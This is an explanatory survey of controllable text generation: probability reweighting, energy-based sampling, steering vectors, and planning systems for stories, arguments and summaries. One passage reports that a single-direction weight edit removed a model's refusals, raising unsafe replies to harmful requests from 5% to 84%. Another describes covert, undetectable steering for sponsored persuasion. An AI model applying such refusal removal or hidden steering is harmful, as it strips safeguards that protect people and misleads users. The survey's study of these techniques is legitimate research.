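The expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the model they steer, and they don't need much data. After roughly three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text, one pair reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3, whose weights they didn't have. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely words, but this was enough to lower the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

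Steering a model away from one attribute does not necessarily produce the opposite one. Liu and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively and tried to steer it towards positive text. With both the positive expert and the negative anti-expert, 36.4% of continuations were positive, compared with 4.4% with the anti-expert alone.

One illustration shows how this kind of steering affects content. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic anti-expert assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his", so the formula makes "his" more likely. The man may then grab his coat instead of the woman. The text is less toxic because it describes a different event. Most users who want to avoid toxicity would accept that, but a user who wanted the assault reported without offensive language would not.

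Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting existing sentences, replacing GPT-2 with a model trained to reproduce its input. Steering towards negative sentiment turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into a claim that oat milk is toxic and bad for the environment. When they steered towards positive sentiment, a complaint about rude staff at a restaurant with great food became "A very nice restaurant". The model received the full original sentence, but the expert and anti-expert scored only the new text, so the steering affected the facts as strongly as the wording. Liu and colleagues present these as early examples and say that rewriting needs more work.

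A developer can even make the anti-expert from the frozen model itself. Yang (2023), in *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs*, describes a method called PREADD, which computes the next-word probabilities twice, once normally and once with a prefix $r$ that encourages toxic text. It then samples in proportion to

$$P(x_t \mid r, x_{<t})^{\alpha}\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1-\alpha}$$

with a negative $\alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$, this equals the ordinary probability multiplied by the ratio of the ordinary to the prefixed one, so words that the toxic prefix makes more likely lose weight. The formula is the same as that of DExperts with only an anti-expert, but here the contrast comes from a sentence of instructions and needs no training.

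### Blending several controls

Because these methods multiply probabilities, a program can apply several controls at once and give each its own strength. Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, extended GeDi in this way for stories:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \prod_i p(c_i \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega_i}$$

The exponents $\omega_i$ add up to a fixed total, so a user can specify a blend such as 75% business and 25% sports. Lin and Riedl generated the next sentence after "The people gathered to protest the court's ruling last week" with five such blends, including these:

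| Sports | Business | What happens in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | A coach in a wheelchair has gone to hospital |
| 50% | 50% | A few people join the players |
| 25% | 75% | The company that owns the team pays a $1,000 fine |
| 0% | 100% | A bankruptcy judge says that a bank has defaulted on loans |

The content jumps from one event to another even though the weights change smoothly. The order isn't perfect either, since a classifier gave the even blend a higher sports score than the blend with 75% sports. Across many such series, the order of the sentences matched the weights better than chance, and stronger overall control improved the match. Stronger control also raised perplexity, roughly in proportion up to twice GeDi's usual strength and much more steeply beyond that.

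Users of Lin and Riedl's program can also assign topics to parts of a story. The program gives each topic the most weight in the middle of its range and less towards the ends. When Lin and Riedl asked for a ten-sentence story with sports in the first half and science in the second, the story stayed on sports until the eighth sentence, then turned to problems with a computer game. Earlier sentences are part of the prompt for later ones, so they can keep a story on its old topic after the weights have changed.

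### Sampling a whole text

Reweighting can't revise a word once it has been written, however well a classifier predicts the rest. This matters when a condition depends on the whole text, such as a missing sentence that has to fit what comes after it. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, therefore treat the text as a single object with an energy, a number that is low when the text meets the conditions:

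$$E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y), \qquad p(y) \propto e^{-E(y)}$$

Each $f_i$ scores the text $y$ on one condition, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. If the scores are $\log p(y)$ for fluency and $\log p(a \mid y)$ for an attribute, and both weights are 1, the formula gives $p(y)\,p(a \mid y)$, which is Bayes' rule again, applied to the finished text.

Nobody can list every possible text to compute these probabilities, so COLD approaches a good sample by gradual revision:

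1. GPT-2 writes a draft of fixed length, and the program stores a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position.
2. The program computes the gradient of the energy and moves all the scores a small step in the direction that lowers it. It also adds random noise, so that different runs produce different texts.
3. It repeats this step 2,000 times with less and less noise.
4. At each position, it chooses the word with the highest score from among GPT-2's likeliest candidates.

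Steps 2 and 3 use a procedure called Langevin dynamics. With $\eta$ for the step size and $\epsilon$ for the noise, each update is

$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta \nabla E(\tilde y) + \epsilon$$

In "The ___ has eight legs", the words after the gap raise the score of "spider". A left-to-right model would have to guess the word from "The" alone.

Unlike PPLM's objective, the energy can include a term for content that must stay the same. Qin and colleagues used one to rewrite story endings after a change earlier in the story, rewarding endings that fitted the new events and shared phrases with the original ending. They compared COLD with GPT-2 continuing the changed story without regard to the old ending. On a scale from 1 to 3, people rated COLD's endings higher for preserving the original (1.82 against 1.21) but slightly lower for coherence (2.12 against 2.30). The content term counts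 shared sequences of two or three words, so it preserves wording as well as content, and a faithful rewrite in a different style would score badly on it.

COLD's main drawback is that it is slow. With the largest version of GPT-2, it took about 34 seconds to produce one sample. Qin and colleagues also compared it with Mix-and-Match, a discrete sampler that revises words instead of scores and doesn't use gradients. With models of similar size, Mix-and-Match took 33.5 seconds and COLD took 22.7. Mix-and-Match's story endings stayed close to the originals but fitted the new events less well, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the sampler getting stuck near its starting point.

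*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which changes this approach in two ways. First, it reduces computation. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and MuCoLa revises one embedding per position instead of a score for every word. For the large version of GPT-2, this means 1,280 numbers per position instead of about 50,000. Second, after each step, MuCoLa replaces each revised embedding with that of the nearest real word. Without this replacement, most low-energy texts were garbled.

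The second change is to use thresholds instead of fixed weights. A user can require a toxicity probability below 0.1, for example, and MuCoLa looks for a likely text that meets this limit. With $f_i$ now measuring how far the text is from what the user wants and $\epsilon_i$ for the limit, the energy is

$$E(y) = -\log P(y) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\epsilon_i - f_i(y)\big)$$

The program raises $\lambda_i$ while the text breaks the limit and lowers it towards zero once the text complies, so that eventually only the language model's own probabilities matter. The cubed scores in the soup example always reward more praise, whereas a threshold accepts a mildly positive text. But it would also accept a positive text about a different meal, because it limits how strongly the text is steered and doesn't control the subject.

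*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) adds adjustable biases to the language model's word scores and tunes them to lower the energy. The model still writes from left to right, choosing each word based on the earlier ones, so the text becomes fluent sooner and needs fewer rounds of revision. For sentiment control, BOLT was seven times as fast as competing methods, and people found its text more fluent in 74.4% of the samples.

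Text-diffusion models build this kind of revision into the language model itself. They learn to turn noise into text over many rounds, and a classifier's gradient can shift the draft between rounds. Their training includes rough drafts, whereas COLD and MuCoLa evaluate rough drafts with GPT-2, which trained only on finished text. A classifier that steers a diffusion model also needs to train on rough drafts, just as FUDGE's classifier has to train on fragments, because both judge unfinished text.

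### Steering vectors

The energy methods compute new gradients for every text. A steering vector requires one calculation, which a developer can reuse for any prompt. The developer runs the model on the same prompts with and without an attribute, records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and averages the difference:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{style}}(x) - h_{\text{neutral}}(x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

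Dividing $r$ by its length gives its direction, $\hat r$. During generation, the program replaces the layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the attribute.

*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) tests whether a single direction can capture a style. Xu and Sheng gave chat models 10,000 harmless instructions, first with no system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and then with one that described a style. They computed a direction at each layer and had GPT-4 choose the direction that worked best.

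They then built the direction into the model's weights instead of adding it during generation. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the model's main activations, the edit is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat r \hat r^{\top} W$$

This scales the part of the matrix's output that lies along the style direction by $1 + \alpha$. Setting $\alpha = -1$ would remove that part. The model is no longer strictly frozen, but the edit needs no training and doesn't slow generation.

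Xu and Sheng worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and averaged their results over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 judged whether each reply had the style and rated its overall quality out of 10. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Version | Replies in the requested style | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0% | 7.89 |
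| Edited, strength 1.0 | 45% | 5.23 |
| Edited, best strength for each style | 95% | 7.13 |

The best strengths were between 1.1 and 1.4, so a small error in the setting can make the results much worse. Directions could also be added together, and combining pessimistic and poetic worked in 95% of replies. A system prompt scored 99% on the eight single styles, but the edit, unlike a prompt, takes up no space in the conversation and can't be lost when the conversation gets long.

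Several of these "styles" include content. The "concise" system prompt limits answers to 50 words, and the "verbose" one calls for background, examples and history. The "pessimistic" prompt instructs the model to regard all effort as useless, which is an opinion. The direction will include all of these, because it includes every average difference that the prompt makes. In one example, an image model described a street with a stop sign, a passing car and several people walking. After Xu and Sheng added the pessimistic direction, the model described the sign and the car, left out the people, and also mentioned stone lions beneath red columns.

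Scores on tests of knowledge fell by about a point or less, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 3's score fell from 59.1 to 55.6, and Qwen2.5's from 60.2 to 56.8. Xu and Sheng suggest the edited models were slightly more likely to make confident, unsupported statements. If so, editing the models' style also changed some of the content of their answers.

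A single direction can only strengthen something the model can already do. When Xu and Sheng tried to make a model reply as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the replies were inconsistent and lacked the expertise. The style also disappeared when a model refused a harmful request. They removed the refusals with the same kind of edit, which raised the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests from 5% to 84% in Llama 3.

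Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, address the problem of unwanted differences in the training examples. They train a small network that turns an attribute word, such as "positive", into extra keys and values for the frozen model to use alongside the prompt. If the examples are film reviews, the network could learn to produce film reviews as well as positive text. They therefore train a second network to represent the collection $d$ as a whole and subtract its effect:

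$$\log p(x \mid a) \approx \log p(x \mid a, d) - \lambda \log p(x \mid d)$$

This removes the features common to all the reviews, much as GeDi's comparison does, but it doesn't hold the subject fixed. For the prompt "The issue focused on", the positive sample is about the value of dialogue and the negative one is about medical treatment.

### What each method needs

A developer's choice often depends on how much access the model's owner allows.

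| Method | Access to the language model | What the developer adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | Next-word probabilities | A classifier trained on unfinished texts |
| GeDi, Plug-and-Blend | Next-word probabilities | A small model with opposite control codes |
| DExperts | Next-word probabilities | A small expert and anti-expert |
| PREADD | Next-word probabilities, with and without a prefix | A prefix that describes the unwanted attribute |
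| COLD, BOLT | Weights, to compute gradients | Scoring functions that have gradients |
| MuCoLa | Weights, to compute gradients | Classifiers that use the model's own embeddings |
| Attribute Alignment | Weights, to compute gradients in training | Labelled text and a small network |
| Steering vectors | Activations, or weights to edit | Contrasting prompts or texts |

The reweighting methods need the least access, but any extra model they use must divide text into the same tokens as the model it steers. All of these methods require more access than seeing the finished text, and the company that runs the model has enough access to use any of them.

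### Steering that users cannot see

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how this difference in access lets a company steer a model after it computes its word probabilities but before it chooses the words, without changing the weights or adding a hidden prompt that a user could extract. Some systems already alter word probabilities slightly to watermark their text, so companies have the means to do this at scale.

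Camargo's main result is that nobody can identify this kind of steering from the output alone. Let $P$ be a model's next-word probabilities and $Q$ any other set that uses only words possible under $P$. Adding $\lambda s(w)$ to the model's score for each word, with

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

multiplies each probability by $Q(w)/P(w)$ and so produces exactly $Q$. In the soup example, a steered model that says "delicious" 39% of the time is indistinguishable from an unsteered one that learned to say it 39% of the time. An auditor can find that a service is biased without being able to tell whether the bias comes from training, a hidden prompt or steering.

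Camargo worries about "probability placement", in which an assistant becomes slightly more likely to recommend a sponsor's product, call it reliable, or mention a competitor's faults. No single reply would have to contain a false statement or look like an advertisement. A government could also require answers about regulation to emphasize consumer protection over costs, or the reverse. The company running the assistant could vary the strength of the steering by how easily each user seems to be persuaded. All of these would change the content, because they affect which facts and recommendations a reader receives.

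Camargo argues that this is possible but offers no evidence that any major provider does it. A hidden system prompt could have much the same effect, although users can sometimes extract it. Auditors could learn more by comparing the service with a reference copy of the model, or by asking the service to compare two brands many times in both orders. Camargo proposes that, to make the cause identifiable, companies run their models on hardware that can produce a signed record of the weights and steering rules in use. The record would show which rules a company applied, but people would still have to decide whether those rules were fair.

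## Written plans: deciding the content before the wording

Steering methods act while a model is choosing its words, so they tend to change the content and the wording together. A planning system settles the content first and words it afterwards. With $u$ for the input, such as a title or a list of facts, $z$ for the plan and $s$ for the requested style, the earlier sum over plans becomes

$$p(x \mid u, s) = \sum_z p(z \mid u)\; p(x \mid z, s, u)$$

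The first factor is the planner and the second is surface realisation, and only the second depends on the style. If the planner also depends on the style, the first factor becomes $p(z \mid u, s)$, and a change of style can change the plan.

Leaving $s$ out of the planner isn't enough to keep the content fixed, though. The plan must include every fact that matters, because the realiser will fill any gap with facts of its own, which may differ between styles. The realiser must express the whole plan and add nothing to it. The plan must also leave the wording open. If the plan for the kettle complaint contains "died", the casual wording has already been chosen.

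### Choosing keyphrases, then a style

Hua and Wang's 2019 system uses both a planner and style labels. Its input is a topic statement and a bank of keyphrases, which are short noun and verb phrases that the text might use. For each sentence, a recurrent planning network picks some keyphrases and predicts a style, and a second recurrent network then writes the sentence.

Let $h_k$ be the numbers that represent keyphrase $k$, and let $v_{j,k}$ be 1 if the planner picks that phrase for sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise. The phrases picked for the sentence add up to $m_j = \sum_k v_{j,k} h_k$. The planner uses $m_j$ to update its internal state, $r_j$, and keeps a running total of everything it has picked so far, $q_j = \sum_{i \le j} m_i$. The probability that it picks phrase $k$ for the next sentence is

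$$P(v_{j+1,k} = 1) = \sigma\big(w^\top r_j + q_j W h_k\big)$$

Here $w$ and $W$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The first term is the same for every phrase, so it mainly affects how many phrases the planner picks. The second term compares phrase $k$ with those already used, so the planner can learn to avoid repetition and keep related phrases close together.

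The planner then predicts a probability for each style type from the phrases it has just picked:

$$\hat t_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_s^\top \tanh(W_s [m_j; r_j])\big)$$

The square brackets join two lists of numbers, and tanh limits each result to between −1 and 1. The most probable type becomes the sentence's style label, $t_j$, which the second network uses for every word:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tanh(W_o [g_i; c_i; e_i; t_j])\big)$$

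The network's state, $g_i$, depends on the previous word and the planner's state. The other two inputs are weighted averages of the topic statement ($c_i$) and the keyphrase bank ($e_i$), with the weights recomputed for each word. Because $e_i$ covers the whole bank, including phrases the planner did not pick, the realiser can depart from the plan. Training minimises the sum of three losses, for the words, the keyphrase choices and the style labels.

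Hua and Wang tried the system on three tasks:

- **Counter-arguments.** The system replies to a political post on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, using keyphrases from Wikipedia and news passages found by a search. Each sentence is a claim, a premise (a reason or example) or "functional" (a stock phrase such as "I understand what you said").
- **Wikipedia introductions.** The system writes the opening paragraph for either ordinary or Simple English Wikipedia, as the user requests. The keyphrases come from both real paragraphs, and a sentence's style is its length, in four bands.
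- **Scientific abstracts.** The system receives a paper's title and the technical terms in its abstract. This task has no style labels.

For arguments, the system scored significantly higher than all the comparison systems on two measures of overlap with human-written replies. For abstracts, it reached a BLEU score of 20.3, compared with 18.1 for a network without a planner. A third system scored 30.0, but it also had data on how the terms were related. The Wikipedia results show how much each part contributed:

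| Version | BLEU, ordinary Wikipedia | BLEU, Simple Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planner | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Planner, no style labels | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| Planner and style labels | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Style labels, with keyphrases matched to the real sentences | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Three people also rated 30 texts per task from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the score with style labels, then the score without them.

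| Rating | Arguments | Human-written arguments | Wikipedia | Human-written Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 3.99, 3.03 | 4.81 | 3.38, 2.99 | 4.84 |
| Correctness | 2.78, 2.26 | 3.90 | 3.24, 2.89 | 4.73 |
| Richness of content | 2.61, 2.03 | 3.48 | 3.43, 3.50 | 4.49 |

The style labels therefore helped, but they describe content as well as wording. Whether a sentence makes a claim or gives a reason is part of what it says, which may be why the argument labels raised the ratings for content as well as grammar. The length bands also track the amount of content. In human-written Wikipedia paragraphs, sentences in the shortest band contain 2.0 keyphrases on average and those in the longest contain 9.0.

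The system also predicts the style from the chosen content, so users don't set it. The one style they do choose, ordinary or simple Wikipedia, goes into the planner, which learns to pick different keyphrases for each. This is a sensible way to imitate the two encyclopedias, but it lets style change the plan, as in $p(z \mid u, s)$. Hua and Wang's ablation removes the sentence labels, so it doesn't test whether changing a label while keeping the same keyphrases preserves the facts.

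Samples from Hua and Wang's system suggest that its facts are often unreliable. In the simple style, the system wrote that Moon Jae-in was president of South Korea from 2012 to 2017 and again from 2014 to 2017. In the ordinary style, it gave a different set of impossible dates. It also began one counter-argument about abortion with a stock phrase agreeing with the post it was supposed to rebut. Hua and Wang observe that their system overuses such phrases.

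### Plans made of facts

Other planners differ mainly in what they write down. The kettle complaint, "This kettle is rubbish. It died after two days", could have any of these plans:

| Format | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Ordered facts | (kettle, quality, poor), then (kettle, working life, two days) |
| Storyline | rubbish → died |
| Keyphrases with positions | Sentence 1: "rubbish" at word 4. Sentence 2: "two days" at words 4 and 5 |
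| Questions and answers | What is the kettle like? Rubbish. How long did it last? Two days |
| Outline | A customer's new kettle fails within two days, and the customer complains |

A plan that lists only the facts in order leaves the wording almost entirely open. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) used this format in *Step-by-Step* to turn database entries into text. An entry might record that John was born in London and that his employer is IBM. These two facts allow 12 plans, which differ in the order of the facts, the name that begins each fact, and whether the text has one sentence or two. The same plan can still be worded in several ways, such as "John works for IBM" and "John is employed by IBM".

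The planner lists every possible plan and scores each one, without a neural network, by how often its features occur in human-written descriptions. For example, writers use "is managed by" rather than "is the manager of" in 68% of cases. A neural translation model then turns the highest-scoring plan into text, one sentence at a time.

Moryossef and colleagues compared a system that had an explicit planner with a strong neural network that had none. The first author checked 440 facts in the output without knowing which system had written each one.

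| | With a plan | Without a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Facts left out | 6 | 41 |
| Facts expressed wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Facts repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

Readers found the two systems equally fluent. This is strong evidence that planning protects content, though the task suited planning unusually well because it began with a full list of facts, which few writing tasks do. As *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), a follow-up, explains, the text has to express all the facts in the input and no others, so the planner never has to decide what to include, and a program can check that every plan is complete.

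The method has other drawbacks. Writing each sentence separately makes errors less likely, but it prevents the system from using pronouns. A text about the astronaut William Anders begins all three of its sentences with his full name. The number of plans also grows very quickly, from 1,295 for one set of four facts to 9,460 for a set of five. The plans still fix some of the style because they specify where each sentence ends, so expressing the same facts in short, simple sentences would require a different plan.

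### Storylines and keyphrases

A story has no list of facts to start from, so the planner has to invent the content. *Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reduced the plan to one word per sentence. A program made a storyline for each of 98,161 five-sentence stories about everyday events by picking the most important word from each sentence. One network learned to write storylines from titles, and another learned to write stories from the title and storyline.

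The planner produced "work → fix → called → found → day" for the title "The Virus". The resulting story is about a computer virus that the owner can't fix, so a repair company comes and finds it. A model without a planner wrote three times that Tim was working on a project. In paired comparisons, people preferred the planned stories to the unplanned ones by 41% to 34%, with the rest tied. The gap was larger, 39% to 16%, when they judged which story kept to the title better.

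A five-word storyline leaves most of the events to the realiser, which can contradict itself from one planned word to the next. In one story, Joe needs glasses but has no money, then finds a pair he likes and buys them.

Yao and colleagues also tried a planner that chose each storyline word only after the previous sentence was written. People preferred stories with the whole storyline planned in advance by 50% to 30%. *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020) found the opposite with a transformer that looked up relevant background knowledge. Planning one sentence at a time, rather than all at once, reduced repetition from 23.9% to 20.0%. Without the background knowledge, repetition fell only from 24.0% to 23.6%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from looking up fresh knowledge for each sentence, not from when the plan was made.

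*PAIR* (Hua and Wang, 2020) makes the plan much more specific. A planner assigns keyphrases to sentences and predicts each keyphrase's position. A program builds a template with the keyphrases in place and blanks everywhere else, and the language model BART fills the blanks. The system then blanks out the least probable words and fills them again, for five rounds.

With plans taken from the human-written text, BART's BLEU score for arguments rose from 6.8 with unordered keyphrases to 26.4 when the plan assigned each keyphrase to a sentence, and to 36.1 when it also gave their positions. However, plans with positions already put some of the human-written text's words in the right places, which raises BLEU by itself. The gains were much smaller with plans from PAIR's own planner, which often put phrases in the wrong position, and for opinion articles the BLEU score was about the same as with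 unordered keyphrases.

Human ratings are a fairer test of quality. Raters gave arguments from the full system 3.76 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.28 for those generated from unordered keyphrases. The version without positions did slightly better than the full system, at 3.97, and also scored higher for fluency. Grouping related phrases seems to help readers more than fixing each phrase's exact position.

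PAIR's revision step, meant to improve the wording, can also easily change the content. In an argument about whether Donald Trump is a communist, the first draft said that he would need a coherent ideology, "Which is unlikely". The revised version said, "He does not". The plan had no keyphrases for that sentence, so it didn't determine how strong the claim should be. Hua and Wang count replacing "a research fellow" with "a graduate student" as a paraphrase, although these are different jobs. They also found that revision often introduced wrong numbers and dates into news and opinion articles.

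### Questions and answers

*Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) plans a text as an ordered list of question-answer pairs, because a keyphrase alone doesn't specify what the text should say about it. For example, a blueprint for an article about the Shelby Mustang pairs the question of who built the car from 1969 to 1970 with the answer "Ford".

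The most faithful version plans and writes one sentence at a time. The paper compares it with the same language model, LongT5, trained without blueprints. A separate model measured the share of sentences supported by the source material, and trained annotators picked the best summary from several systems.

| Task | Supported, no plan | Supported, with blueprint | Ranked best, no plan | Ranked best, with blueprint |
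| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from web pages | 82.5% | 84.8% | 49% | 30% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 56.1% | 64.4% | 35% | 28% |
| Summaries of TV episodes | 8.4% | 20.8% | 42% | 44% |

Blueprints made the text more faithful on every task, especially the hardest. But when annotators judged how informative and fluent the summaries were, they clearly preferred the model without a plan on the easiest task.

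The questions are important. Another version, which wrote its summaries from the answers alone, produced a summary of an episode of the crime series *CSI* in which the investigation led to "Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". Jackpot's is a restaurant where the victim had eaten. The plan included the right name but not its role in the story, so the realiser filled in a wrong one.

Users can also edit a blueprint. In one example, a user removed a question about other extinct dogs from a plan about the Old English Bulldog and added one about what the breed was for. The new text no longer mentioned other extinct dogs and said people bred the bulldog for fighting. Deleting every question with no answer in the source made the text more faithful on all three tasks, though slightly less informative on most measures.

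The experiment closest to a change of style simplified the text by limiting each sentence to one question and answer. The ordinary version of a text about the writer Abraham Verghese said that he was born in Ethiopia, where his parents, teachers from Kerala, lived. The simple version gave his birthplace in one sentence and his parents' job and origin in the next, but left out that they had lived in Ethiopia. Across the three tasks, the simpler summaries usually overlapped less with the human-written ones, which Narayan and colleagues interpret as a loss of information.

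### Outlines for long texts

Once language models could follow written instructions, developers could ask for an outline in plain English and needed no special planning network. Yang describes two such systems for stories of several thousand words. The first, Re3, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns a premise into a setting, a list of characters and an outline.
2. For each new passage, a program builds a prompt from the relevant parts of the plan and the story so far, and the model writes several continuations.
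3. Other models rank the continuations by how well they fit the story and the premise.
4. An editing step records facts about each character and corrects contradictions in the best continuation.

Readers found Re3's stories significantly more coherent and closer to the premise than those of a model that simply kept writing. Removing the plan or the ranking made the stories clearly worse, but removing the editing step, which checked details afterwards, made little difference.

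The second system, DOC, makes the outline more detailed before writing begins. It splits each point into smaller events and notes where each takes place and which characters are involved. A separate controller then steers each passage towards its event. Readers rated DOC's plots as more coherent and more interesting than Re3's, and closer to the outline. People who wrote a story with each system strongly preferred DOC, including for how much control it gave them. Removing either the added detail or the controller made stories follow the outline less closely. The effects on coherence and interest were inconclusive, so it isn't clear which part made the plots better.

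Tan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models*, had divided planning into stages without using prompts. Their system first writes only the most distinctive words of an article, then adds less distinctive ones, and completes the text in the last stage. With plans $c_1$ to $c_K$, the probability is

$$p(x, c_1, \dots, c_K \mid u) = p(c_1 \mid u) \prod_{k=2}^{K} p(c_k \mid c_{k-1}, u)\; p(x \mid c_K, u)$$

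Raters judged 86% of the sentences in the planning model's news articles coherent with what came before, compared with 70% for BART without a plan. But coherent articles could still be false. The model turned a plan that began with "beckham", "liverpool", "bayern" and "chelsea" into a report that an England striker named Ashley Beckham had joined Newcastle.

RePA, a more recent system from Liu and Chang's *Writing Like the Best* (2025), takes its plan from an existing text. It is designed to write a factual text on a new topic in the manner of a single example, such as a profile of one university based on that of another. For each sentence of the example, a language model such as GPT-4 writes questions and replaces the old topic with the new one. The system then searches for answers, discards low-confidence ones, and writes a new sentence from the rest. It also keeps a summary of the text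 so far to avoid repetition.

The confidence check handles plans that don't fit the subject. An encyclopedia entry on one Russian district gives the district's name in the Chuvash language, but the district RePA has to describe has no such name. A system that followed the plan strictly would have to invent one. Liu and Chang report that RePA produced more factual and consistent texts than earlier methods on Wikipedia articles, event descriptions and university profiles. Language models scored the texts, and their scores agreed well with human judgements.

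RePA changes a text's facts and keeps its form, whereas the usual aim is to change the style and keep the content. By the definitions used here, though, much of what RePA copies is content, because the form includes which questions a text answers and in what order.

### Errors that start in the plan

A realiser is trained on plans extracted from real texts, but in use it has to work from plans generated by a model. Tan and colleagues measured the effect by scoring how far sets of generated articles were from real news (lower is better). A two-stage version of their system scored 39.9. The same realiser scored 30.2 with plans taken from real articles, and real articles scored 25.6. Using plans from real articles therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the system's output and real news, which suggests that planning was a bigger weakness than wording.

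Replacing some phrases in the training plans with random ones trained the realiser to cope with mistakes in a plan. Without this step, the two-stage system scored 47.2. But the same training also teaches the realiser not to follow its plan exactly, which is a disadvantage for a user who wants the content to stay fixed.

Narayan and colleagues tested complete separation, with one model writing the whole blueprint and a second writing the text from the blueprint and the source. On answers from web pages, the source supported only 61.4% of the second model's sentences, compared with 82.5% for the model without a plan. The first model wrote poor blueprints, and the second built on them. The versions that did well used a single model for both steps, so the steps were less independent than the factorisation assumes.

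A system can also follow its plan exactly and repeat an error in it. One blueprint included the question of what year Verghese's novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, with the answer "2007", and the system wrote that it won that year. The novel came out in 2009 and never won the prize. Unlike with an ordinary model, an editor can find the mistake in the blueprint and remove it before the system writes the sentence.

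### Where the plans come from

People rarely publish their plans, so researchers have to reconstruct them from finished texts. Moryossef and colleagues could match a plan to only 76% of their training descriptions. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) extends blueprints to texts that cite their sources. It used models to generate ten questions for every sentence and ten more for each summary. The models that wrote the questions were trained on two collections, because training on one alone would have produced only one kind of question.

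A plan extracted this way records what a program could find in the text, which isn't necessarily what the writer decided beforehand. Narayan and colleagues chose which questions to keep partly based on where their answers appeared in a sentence. Rephrasing a sentence could therefore change its plan, even if the facts stayed the same.

Plans that models write are also duller than those extracted from human writing. *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (Peng, 2022) describes them as often repetitive, boring and at odds with common sense. Peng's group used other models to score candidate plans for relevance, coherence and the order of events, and combined these scores with the planner's probabilities. They also added labels to the plan that mark whether one event happened before or after another, which helped a model write flashbacks. With these labels, a plan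 can specify that events be told out of chronological order, which a plain list of events can't do.

Peng notes that language models tend to turn even a good plan into plain, dull prose. The group built separate systems for similes, metaphors and puns to make the prose livelier.

### Plans that already contain wording

One way to make a vague plan more specific is to put more of the text into it. In *DYPLOC*, Hua, Sreevatsa and Wang (2021) did this for opinion articles. Their plan is an unordered set of items, each with some names and concepts and, in many cases, a complete sentence stating a claim. They argue that disconnected concepts can't express a consistent position, and that full sentences also carry persuasive style.

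The system chooses the order as it writes. For every word, it computes a separate set of probabilities from each item $z_i$ and combines them with weights $d$ that depend on the text so far:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_i d(z_i \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_i)$$

This avoids a separate planner whose mistakes would carry over into the text. People found the resulting articles more coherent and richer in content than those of competing systems.

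But the plan now contains much of the wording. For Reddit arguments, the concepts alone covered 16.9% of the words in the human-written text, while the complete items, with names and claims, covered 52.4%. If a user asks for a gentler version of the same argument, changing the style label in $p(x \mid z, s, u)$ won't be enough, because $z$ already contains the forceful phrasing. Someone has to rewrite the claims first and decide whether softening each one would change what it asserts.

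## Hidden plans, and whether the text follows the plan

A plan made of words already contains some of the wording of the text. Some planning systems avoid this by storing the plan as a latent variable, a list of numbers. Nobody can read such a plan, so only an experiment can show whether the text follows it.

### One variable for the plan, others for the sentences

Most of these systems are variational autoencoders, which have two parts. During training, an encoder reads a text $x$ and produces a range of likely values for the plan, $q(z \mid x)$. A decoder then tries to write the same text from a value drawn from that range. To write something new, the program draws $z$ from a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve, and runs the decoder alone. Training raises the right-hand side of

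$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the text. The second charges the model for whatever $z$ records about this text in particular.

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Long and Diverse Text Generation with Planning-based Hierarchical Variational Model*, used latent variables at two levels to write Chinese advertisements for clothes. The input is a list of features, such as a garment's colour and cut. The model works in three steps:

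1. It draws a global variable $z^p$ for the whole text.
2. Using $z^p$ and the list, it divides the features into groups, one group per sentence.
3. For each sentence, it draws a local variable that depends on the group and the earlier sentences, and then writes the sentence.

Removing each kind of variable shows what it contributes:

| Version | Different four-word sequences, as a share of the total | Texts that repeat a four-word sequence |
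| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 72.9% | 3.9% |
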